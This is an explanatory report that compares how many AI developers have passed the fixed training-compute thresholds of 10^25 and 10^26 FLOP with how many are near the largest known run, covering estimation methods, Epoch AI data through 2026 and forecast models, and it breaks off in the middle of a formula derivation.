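# How many organizations can train AI models near the largest scale, and how many can pass fixed compute thresholds

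## Training compute and two ways of counting who can train at scale

AI models such as those behind chatbots get their abilities from training, in which computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Researchers use it as a rough measure of the scale of training, and several governments have set thresholds for it in their AI rules. Reaching the highest levels takes a great many specialised chips, or the money to rent them. The number of organizations that can do this matters to people who study or regulate the industry.

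The number of organizations that can train AI models at the largest scale depends on whether they are measured against a fixed compute threshold or against the largest known training run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a list of models that it believes took more than 10^25 operations to train (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). In mid-2025, twelve developers had at least one model on the list, and two of them had passed 10^26. About five of the twelve had trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute used for xAI's Grok-3, the largest run known at the time.

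### What training compute measures

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP is a total, whereas chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Policy papers sometimes confuse the two: *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives thresholds for whole training runs in operations per second. Because the totals are large and vary widely, people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half of one is a factor of about three.

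Training compute is all the computation used to train one model. It includes pretraining, the long first run over a huge body of text, and post-training, in which developers train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks and learns from a score). It excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer users, and research experiments that never feed into a released model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to the parameters of the deployed model, with specific exclusions. The boundary is not always clear, and techniques such as distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another, need separate guidance.

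Erben and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for counting by training compute. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins and knows it before release. Outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Training compute also correlates with cost, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. The link to capability is imperfect and, in their view, weakening, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute and newer models benefit from extra computation while they work on an answer. A count based on training compute is therefore better evidence of who can afford a given scale than of who has the best model.

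### Two ways to calculate it

Leading developers have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years, so outsiders usually have to work the figure out. If they know the size of the model and the amount of data, they can use a parameter-based formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, called the "forward pass", in which a typical parameter takes part in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The "backward pass" then works out how to change the parameters. Each layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another for the error signal it sends to the layer before. Each calculation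 takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations, for a total of 6. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens are counted each time. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any one token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

The European Commission's guidelines on its AI Act contain a small example, which PPC Land reports. A language model has 3.8 billion parameters and trains on 3.3 trillion tokens:

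6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Solving the formula for training data gives about 16 trillion tokens. Llama used more compute mainly because it has about a hundred times as many parameters, while its training data is only about five times larger.

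The formula is a shortcut and can be inaccurate. For the original transformer of 2017, the design on which today's language models build, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, adds up the operations layer by layer and arrives at 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Applied to the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18, more than a third too high. The excess comes from counting the word-embedding tables, which hold about 62 million of the parameters but are used only to look up values, not for arithmetic. Without them the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18. An error of this size hardly matters when the thresholds being compared are a factor of ten apart.

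When the model's size is secret but something is known about the machines, analysts turn to a hardware-based formula:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' advertised peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. One of its examples is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model from OpenAI that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At an assumed 30% utilization, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The Grok-3 figure in the database *Compute-intensive models*, 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP, uses the same kind of calculation, starting from a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the time they ran.

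Epoch AI prefers the parameter-based formula where it has the inputs, since the hardware-based one usually requires a guess about utilization. For some models it has the inputs for neither formula, so it infers training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as five.

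These errors directly affect the counts. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the Epoch AI database, says that at 90% confidence, a "confident" estimate should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 31. The last two margins are at least as wide as the gap between 10^25 and 10^26. Two developers were counted above 10^26 in mid-2025, one of them on the basis of a speculative estimate.

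### The fixed count and the frontier count

A fixed threshold is a level of training compute that stays the same over time, such as 10^25 FLOP. The fixed count is the number of models or organizations above it. The usual thresholds are 10^26 FLOP, from the US executive order of October 2023, and 10^25 FLOP, from the EU's AI Act. They became standard because the first was just above the largest training runs of the time and the second was at their level, though *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 threshold arbitrary. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, a threshold above the largest runs covers models with new and hard-to-predict abilities, one at their level covers models that may already be dangerous, and a lower one is more cautious but may burden developers needlessly.

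The other approach starts from the frontier, which is the training compute of the largest run known up to a given date. A moving threshold is a fixed distance below the frontier, so it rises whenever someone completes a larger run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call such thresholds "frontier-connected" and try three distances: half an order of magnitude, one, and one and a half. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses one order of magnitude, counting a model as near the largest run if it took more than 10% as much compute. This report uses the same definition for "near the frontier", and the frontier count is the number of models or organizations near the frontier at a given date.

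GPT-4 illustrates the difference between the two counts. It was the first model at the 10^25 scale, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so it was at the frontier at the time. Its estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP keeps it in the fixed count permanently. But Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 22 times as much compute, so GPT-4 had dropped out of the frontier count by then.

Some definitions of the frontier use rank instead. Epoch AI's data explorer labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released, and another Epoch AI analysis uses the top ten. Ranks work well for measuring how quickly the largest training runs grow, but they can't show how many organizations are keeping up, because the top five always has five members, however far the fifth has fallen behind the first.

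### How fast the frontier moves

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year. Over six years, growth of 6x a year produces training runs more than ten times as large as growth of 4x does. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended a slightly lower estimate of 4–5x a year. For AI models in general since 2010, it finds growth of 4.4x a year.

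If the frontier grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in about 17 months (20 months at 4x, 15 at 6x). A model that sets the record at release should therefore stay near the frontier for roughly a year and a half. After that, its developer has to train a much larger model to remain in the frontier count, but remains in the fixed count without training another.

The size of the largest training run in late 2026 is less certain than the rate at which the largest runs have grown. Epoch AI's summary lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. In October 2026 the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion operations, or 10^27, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that figure is right, the moving threshold for being near the frontier is now just under 10^26, and for now it includes almost the same models as the fixed threshold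 of 10^26. Another year of growth at the usual rate would raise the moving threshold to around 5 × 10^26.

### Other choices that change the answer

Counts based on the same threshold can differ, partly because some count models and others count organizations. The twelve developers on Epoch AI's list accounted for 33 models. Counting models also requires a rule for what makes a model new. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one because R1 is V3 with more post-training. A regulator that counted every released variant would get a higher total from the same training runs. Organizations are easier to tell apart, but counting them requires a rule for which company to count when one trains on another's chips. Here, the developer is the organization that trains the model, whether it owns or rents the chips.

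A list of released models can identify organizations that have trained at a given scale, but not all those that could. Microsoft was among the companies Epoch AI searched first because they had enough hardware for large-scale training, yet it had no model among the 33. Other developers may have trained large models without disclosing them. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) wrote in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, an earlier Epoch AI survey, that identifying the organizations capable of such training would be useful but was outside the survey's scope. Doing so requires data on chips and money. More organizations could probably reach a fixed compute level than have done so, and the gap may well widen as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023.

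Finally, some published counts are running totals, while others include only the newcomers in a single year. Kumar and Manning's forecast contains both. Its median number of models above 10^25 FLOP reaches 165 by the end of 2028, which includes every model that has ever passed the threshold. Its median number within a factor of ten of the largest run is 15 in 2028, which includes only models released that year. The median total above 10^25 FLOP is 117 at the end of 2027, so roughly 48 of the 165 would be new in 2028. The like-for-like difference is therefore about threefold, rather than the elevenfold difference between 165 and 15. Similarly, a running total of organizations still includes a developer that trained one model above 10^25 FLOP and then left the business.

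## Which developers have passed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and which are near the frontier

The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list come from twelve developers. Seven are American, three are Chinese (ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei), one is French (Mistral) and one is the Saudi oil company Aramco. For each developer, the largest model with a numerical estimate compares with xAI's Grok-3, the largest run then known, as follows:

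| Developer | Models on the list | Largest model with an estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok-3 | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 100% | High-precision |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 32% | Speculative |
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 14% | Low-precision |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | 5.2 × 10^25 | 11% | High-precision, but preliminary |
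| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 11% | Low-precision |
| Zhipu | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 8% | Low-precision |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5% | High-precision |
| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5% | Low-precision |
| NVIDIA | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 4% | High-precision |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2% | High-precision |
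| Aramco | 1 | Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2% | Low-precision |
| Inflection | 2 | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2% | High-precision |

Twelve developers had trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP, but only xAI and Anthropic had passed 10^26. Five had trained a model with more than one-tenth of Grok-3's training compute, or 4.64 × 10^25 FLOP: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. None of the other seven had used more than about 8% as much compute as xAI.

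Without the ten entries that Epoch AI labels speculative, the list would shrink from 33 models to 23 but would still include the same twelve developers. All ten come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each of these companies also has better-documented models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight of the ten. It lists OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, because they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and because OpenAI had enough hardware.

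The other two counts are more fragile. Anthropic is above 10^26 FLOP only because of the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. Without that estimate, xAI would be the only developer above 10^26, and Anthropic would also drop out of the frontier count, since its largest model with a firmer estimate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is at 3.6 × 10^25. Meta's place in the frontier count depends on Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time of the estimate. Its largest finished model, Llama 3.1-405B, used 8% as much compute as Grok-3. Without the speculative entries and the unfinished model, the frontier count falls from five to three, and Google is one of the three only because Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, is 8% above the frontier cutoff.

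### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

Many of these figures come from test scores, which Epoch AI also used to find candidate models. It searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models it placed at or above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. On two leaderboards for Chinese models, it used a lower cutoff and considered every model that scored above those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP. This search can miss a model that used a lot of compute but scored poorly.

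Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute from models' scores on common tests, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. The final estimate is the median across all available tests. Easy tests are of little use for estimating the compute of strong models, because scores level off near the top of the curve, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

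A second difficulty is that algorithms improve, so a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI therefore fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama-3 family. To check the method, it left out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest and estimated the compute of the models it had left out. In the last three comparisons, it left out the whole Llama-3 family together.

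| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama-3 family, smallest model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
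| Llama-3 family, middle model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama-3 family, largest model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Five of the seven estimates were too high. The method placed Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama-3 model above 10^25 FLOP, though both used less. It did not wrongly place any model below that threshold. Seven comparisons are too few to establish a bias, but they suggest that the method is more likely to wrongly include models in a count of those above a fixed threshold than to miss them.

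Estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If all of them were too high by that factor, every developer would stay on the 10^25 list, but OpenAI and Google would drop out of the frontier count, reducing it from five to three. GPT-4.5 would fall to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, Gemini 1.0 Ultra to 2.3 × 10^25 and GLM-4-Plus to 1.6 × 10^25. Mistral Large 2 would fall just below 10^25, but Mistral would stay on the list because of Mistral Large, whose compute Epoch AI estimated from its cost. If the estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI scaled up from smaller Claude models, were too high by the same factor, only xAI would be above 10^26.

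If the estimates are instead 2.2 times too low, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra would both pass 10^26 FLOP, bringing the number of developers above that level to four, and Zhipu would become the sixth developer near the frontier. An error of this size in either direction therefore leaves the count above 10^25 at twelve, but the count above 10^26 could range from one to four and the count near the frontier from three to six. The figure for GPT-4.5 may be too low, because Epoch AI groups it with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model when explaining its estimate for Claude Opus 4, yet its figure for Grok-3 is seven times higher than its figure for GPT-4.5.

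At 10^25 FLOP, the doubtful cases are mostly small developers very close to the threshold. Huawei and Aramco are about 10% above it. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. It said the later Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI still recorded Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP because it outperforms Inflection-2.

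Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out that they are above it. Some have estimates whose margin of error extends across the threshold, while others have too little information for an estimate but could be above it, judging by the model's ranking and the developer's resources. If all 22 were above 10^25, the list would grow by two-thirds, to 55 models. The number of developers would probably grow by less, since some of the 22 come from companies already on the list. The 22 include the video generators Seedance, from ByteDance, and Kling, from Kuaishou, a Chinese company that is not among the twelve developers on the list.

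Video models have no standard tests, so Epoch AI estimated their training compute by comparing their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 did better in user comparisons, and both companies had enough chips for a larger run, so Epoch AI judged both models to be above 10^25 FLOP. It found no image generators or models for audio, biology or games that it could place above the threshold.

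By 2025 the score-based method was also becoming less useful for language models. Epoch AI did not apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro because algorithms had improved so much since the comparison models came out that the estimate would have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, because they do extra computation while answering and their scores may relate differently to training compute. Leading developers have released these kinds of models since, which is one reason good estimates have become scarcer.

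### The largest run since 2025

xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, only slightly more than Grok-3, and is still the largest run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips running for 102 days. It based this estimate on what was known about Grok-3, scaled up using xAI's public statements, which it describes as "often vague". At rental prices of about $2 an hour per chip, the run would have cost $490 million. A run one-tenth the size, just large enough to count as near the frontier, would cost roughly $50 million.

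The estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 may be somewhat high. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 246 million H100-hours at full speed would give 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI would have needed a utilization of about 56% to reach 5 × 10^26. At the usual 30–50%, Grok 4 would have used 2.7–4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the estimate for Grok-3. xAI may have achieved unusually high utilization, or done part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. This makes little difference to the frontier count, since Grok-3 alone puts the frontier at 4.6 × 10^26.

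The record has since grown much more slowly than the long-run trend. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year from July 2025, it would be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The New York Times figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that Parekh relayed, nearly 10^27, is about a fifth of that. It is also weaker evidence than an estimate with published calculations. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The question can be resolved by a statement from the developer or, failing that, an estimate from Epoch AI, so a newspaper figure of "nearly" 10^27 would not settle it.

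The slowdown is partly due to developers finding other uses for their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, who attributed the pause in ever-larger pretraining runs to the returns from reasoning training. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the companies were using a lot of compute on experiments to find the best way to train. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that developers have to do such experiments before a long and expensive run, to know that their method is right. A company can therefore greatly increase its total spending on compute without passing another threshold or getting closer to the frontier.

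There may also be larger runs that outsiders do not know about. Epoch AI thinks it likely that the largest models at any time are publicly known, though often only some time after training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news outlet, both OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models in late 2026 that were clearly stronger than anything they had released. Neither company has published how much compute those models took.

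### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The disclosure came out of a debate about how to slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). In reply, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and described the drawbacks of such a limit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

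Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement about compute to Kaplan's post. 机器之心 also reports a version from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who wrote on X that people often overestimate how much compute Claude models need. He said that most of the 2026 models were below 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the capability frontier, and that many were far below it. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed, when asked, that the total includes post-training. This matters because reinforcement learning has become a large part of training, so a figure for pretraining alone would have been much less informative.

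Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the gains in capability. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the capability frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

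Anthropic's loss figures fit this account. The company's model families, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had a pretraining loss of 0.243, better than the 0.248 of the larger Fable 5.1, released a month earlier. Better training methods could explain why the smaller model did better, but so could more training data. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, since it has called for a lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026 and the new figures support its case.

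The disclosure does not settle whether Anthropic has passed 10^26 FLOP, because "most" allows for exceptions, and the largest models are the obvious candidates. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread who has published his own estimates of training compute, noted that the statement is consistent with Fable and Mythos, another of Anthropic's top models, being above 10^26. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably is too and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below, but these are guesses from prices and loss figures. McCandlish's statement also covers only released models, which excludes three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

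The disclosure makes the mid-2025 list's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 look doubtful. It does not apply directly to Opus 4, which came out in 2025, but if stronger Opus models from 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, the estimate is probably too high. Epoch AI's range for Opus 4 was 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If the true figure was near 7 × 10^25, for example, xAI would have been the only developer above 10^26 in mid-2025. Anthropic would still have counted as near the frontier, since the threshold for that was 4.64 × 10^25.

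Test scores are now a poor guide to training compute. On Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests into one number, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Yet 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss, 0.876 against o3's 0.902. An estimate of compute based on capability would put o3 well above GPT-4.5, though o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning on a weaker base model. Radar Digital cautions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures can't be compared with each other because the companies measure loss on different data, but this doesn't affect the comparison between two OpenAI models.

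### What goes into a model's total

Whether a model is above a threshold can also depend on how one counts its compute, and the counts differ most for models built in stages.

Epoch AI aims to count models built on the same base only once, but its list may still contain a few duplicates. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, as one would expect if they shared a base model. GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses of 0.904, and o3's was 0.902. Equal losses don't prove a shared base, and Epoch AI estimated the compute of the two Sonnet models separately, partly from Anthropic's comments about what each had cost. But if 3.7 Sonnet shares a base with 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 and o3 share one with GPT-4o, then the 33 entries correspond to 30 base models, still from twelve developers.

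Continued pretraining is harder to classify. The developer takes a pretrained model and trains it on more text, sometimes months later. Suppose the first run takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the second takes 3 × 10^25. Together they total 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, though neither run reached 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count the total, but Epoch AI's forecast counts only models with a new training run above the threshold, so neither run would qualify. This may already matter in practice. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic both probably work this way, and he guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training.

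Numerical precision affects the estimates more than it affects the definition. Most recent chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. A multiplication counts as one operation at either precision, so two developers who run identical clusters for the same time can differ by a factor of two in total operations. An analyst who estimates compute from the number of chips and their peak speed therefore needs to know which precision the developer used, while one who uses the parameter-based formula does not.

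Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models shows how far such assumptions can shift a figure. He had previously assumed 8-bit training, 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After Anthropic's disclosure he changed his assumptions to 16-bit training, 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

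6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is above 10^26 FLOP, and the second, about a quarter as large, is below it. Both sets of assumptions were attempts to explain the prices Anthropic charges for using the models. He chose the second set to agree with the disclosure, so that agreement doesn't confirm the disclosure.

A distilled "student" model may take little compute to train, even though it could not have become as good without the much larger run that produced its "teacher". Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The question remains open for the 2026 models, and Nesov thinks that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model. McCandlish's reported clarification concerned post-training and did not address whether the totals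 include the compute used to train a teacher or generate synthetic data. If they do not, some Claude models below 10^26 FLOP could depend on a run above that threshold.

### The two counts from 2023 to 2026

Both counts for earlier years come from sorting the models on Epoch AI's list by announcement date. The counts after mid-2025 are minimums, because they add only Grok 4 and the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra to the original list and leave out any other developer that may have passed a threshold since. They include the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4.

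| Date | Largest known run (FLOP) | One-tenth of that run | Developers at or above 10^25 | Developers above 10^26 | Developers near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 3 | 0 | 3 or more |
| End of 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 11 | 0 | 12 or more |
| Mid-2025 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
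| End of 2025 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 12 or more | 2 or more | 4 or more |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, reportedly just under 10^27 | Just under 10^26 | 12 or more | 3 or more | 3 or more |

At the end of 2023, the three developers above 10^25 FLOP were OpenAI, Google and Inflection. Eight more joined them in 2024: Anthropic, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, ByteDance, Zhipu and Aramco. By these estimates, all eleven were also near the frontier, because no model had yet used more compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and one-tenth of its compute was 5 × 10^24 FLOP. More developers were near the frontier than above 10^25 FLOP, because the frontier group also included Alibaba, whose Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

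In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which used about nine times the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and raised the line for being near the frontier from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of developers near the frontier fell by about ten, although none had lost chips or money. On the estimates available, only xAI and Google were above the new line on the day of the release. OpenAI rejoined them later that month with GPT-4.5, and Meta and Anthropic followed in the spring with Llama 4 Behemoth and Claude Opus 4. Meanwhile, the number of developers past the fixed threshold rose from eleven to twelve when Huawei announced Pangu Ultra.

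The counts of developers near the frontier for late 2025 and 2026 are too low because some compute estimates are missing, including those for Google's recent models. Google's largest model with a numerical estimate is still Gemini 1.0 Ultra. That model is exactly at the cutoff for being near the frontier if Grok 4 is the largest run, and far below it if GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI believes that Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro were both above 10^25 FLOP, but did not say by how much. Given Google's hardware, it has very likely trained a larger model since 2023, so the December 2026 count of three developers (OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic) should probably be at least four. Earlier counts also lacked data. For 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it knew of.

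Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade news site, says Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP had "more than doubled". If the comparison was with the list of 33, there would be more than 66 models. The site is not a reliable source for such figures, because the same table gives the growth of frontier compute as about 44-fold a year, roughly ten times Epoch AI's estimate. The number of developers may also have grown much less than the number of models.

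The line for being near the frontier may soon move again. According to 机器之心, Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. In backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, the line would move to 1.5 × 10^26. Of the models on the mid-2025 list, Grok-3 would be above the line, Claude Opus 4 would be exactly on it if the speculative estimate is right, and the rest would be below it.

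## Why the fixed count climbs while the frontier count holds steady

Kumar and Manning forecast these counts in April 2025, and Epoch AI did so in May. In both forecasts, the number of models above a fixed threshold rises by more each year, while the number near the frontier grows slowly or not at all. The difference comes from how developers have divided their compute between large and small models, and a short formula describes most of it.

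### The April 2025 forecast, step by step

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI, which limits what developers can train. They consider this total fairly easy to forecast. They decided against fitting a standard statistical distribution to the sizes of past models because it was unclear whether any fitted well. Their data cover 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because the database still seemed to lack many of that year's smaller models.

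The first step is to project total compute. Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A forecast by Romeo Dean, written for the AI 2027 scenario of future AI development, has compute for AI work growing more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year. Dean's figure combines growth in the number of chips (1.35-fold), in their efficiency (1.65-fold) and in the share of them that companies use for AI (1.5-fold). Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight as the historical one, which they admit is a subjective choice:

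0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1-fold growth a year

Next, they split off the share that goes into training released models, which they put at 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users, experiments and other work.

The forecast then divides training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017–2023. Each tenfold size range received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next tenfold range down took about 9%. The forecast lets the ratio between neighboring ranges vary from about 8 to 12.6.

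This step also requires the size of the largest run, which Kumar and Manning express as a share of all training compute that year. GPT-3 used 46% of the total in 2020, and the largest model in 2022 used 15%. For 2025–2028, they draw the share at random between 5% and 50%, with a median of about 16%.

Finally, the simulation draws models at random from each size range until it has used up the compute for that range, and counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only models released that year.

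| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New models near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Including models further from the largest run raises the count but doesn't change its trend. The median is 6 to 8 new models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, and 20 to 24 within one and a half orders.

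### A formula for both counts

Kumar and Manning simulate the counts and do not give a formula for them, but one follows from their central assumptions and explains why the two counts behave so differently.

Let M be the training compute of the year's largest run, S the total training compute of all models that year, and s = M/S the largest run's share. If a tenfold larger size range always gets ten times as much compute, the share of compute in models up to size m is m/M. Models between size m and a slightly larger size m + dm therefore use S × dm/M in total. Each of them uses m, so there are (S/M) × dm/m of them, or dm/(s × m). Adding these up from size a to size b gives:

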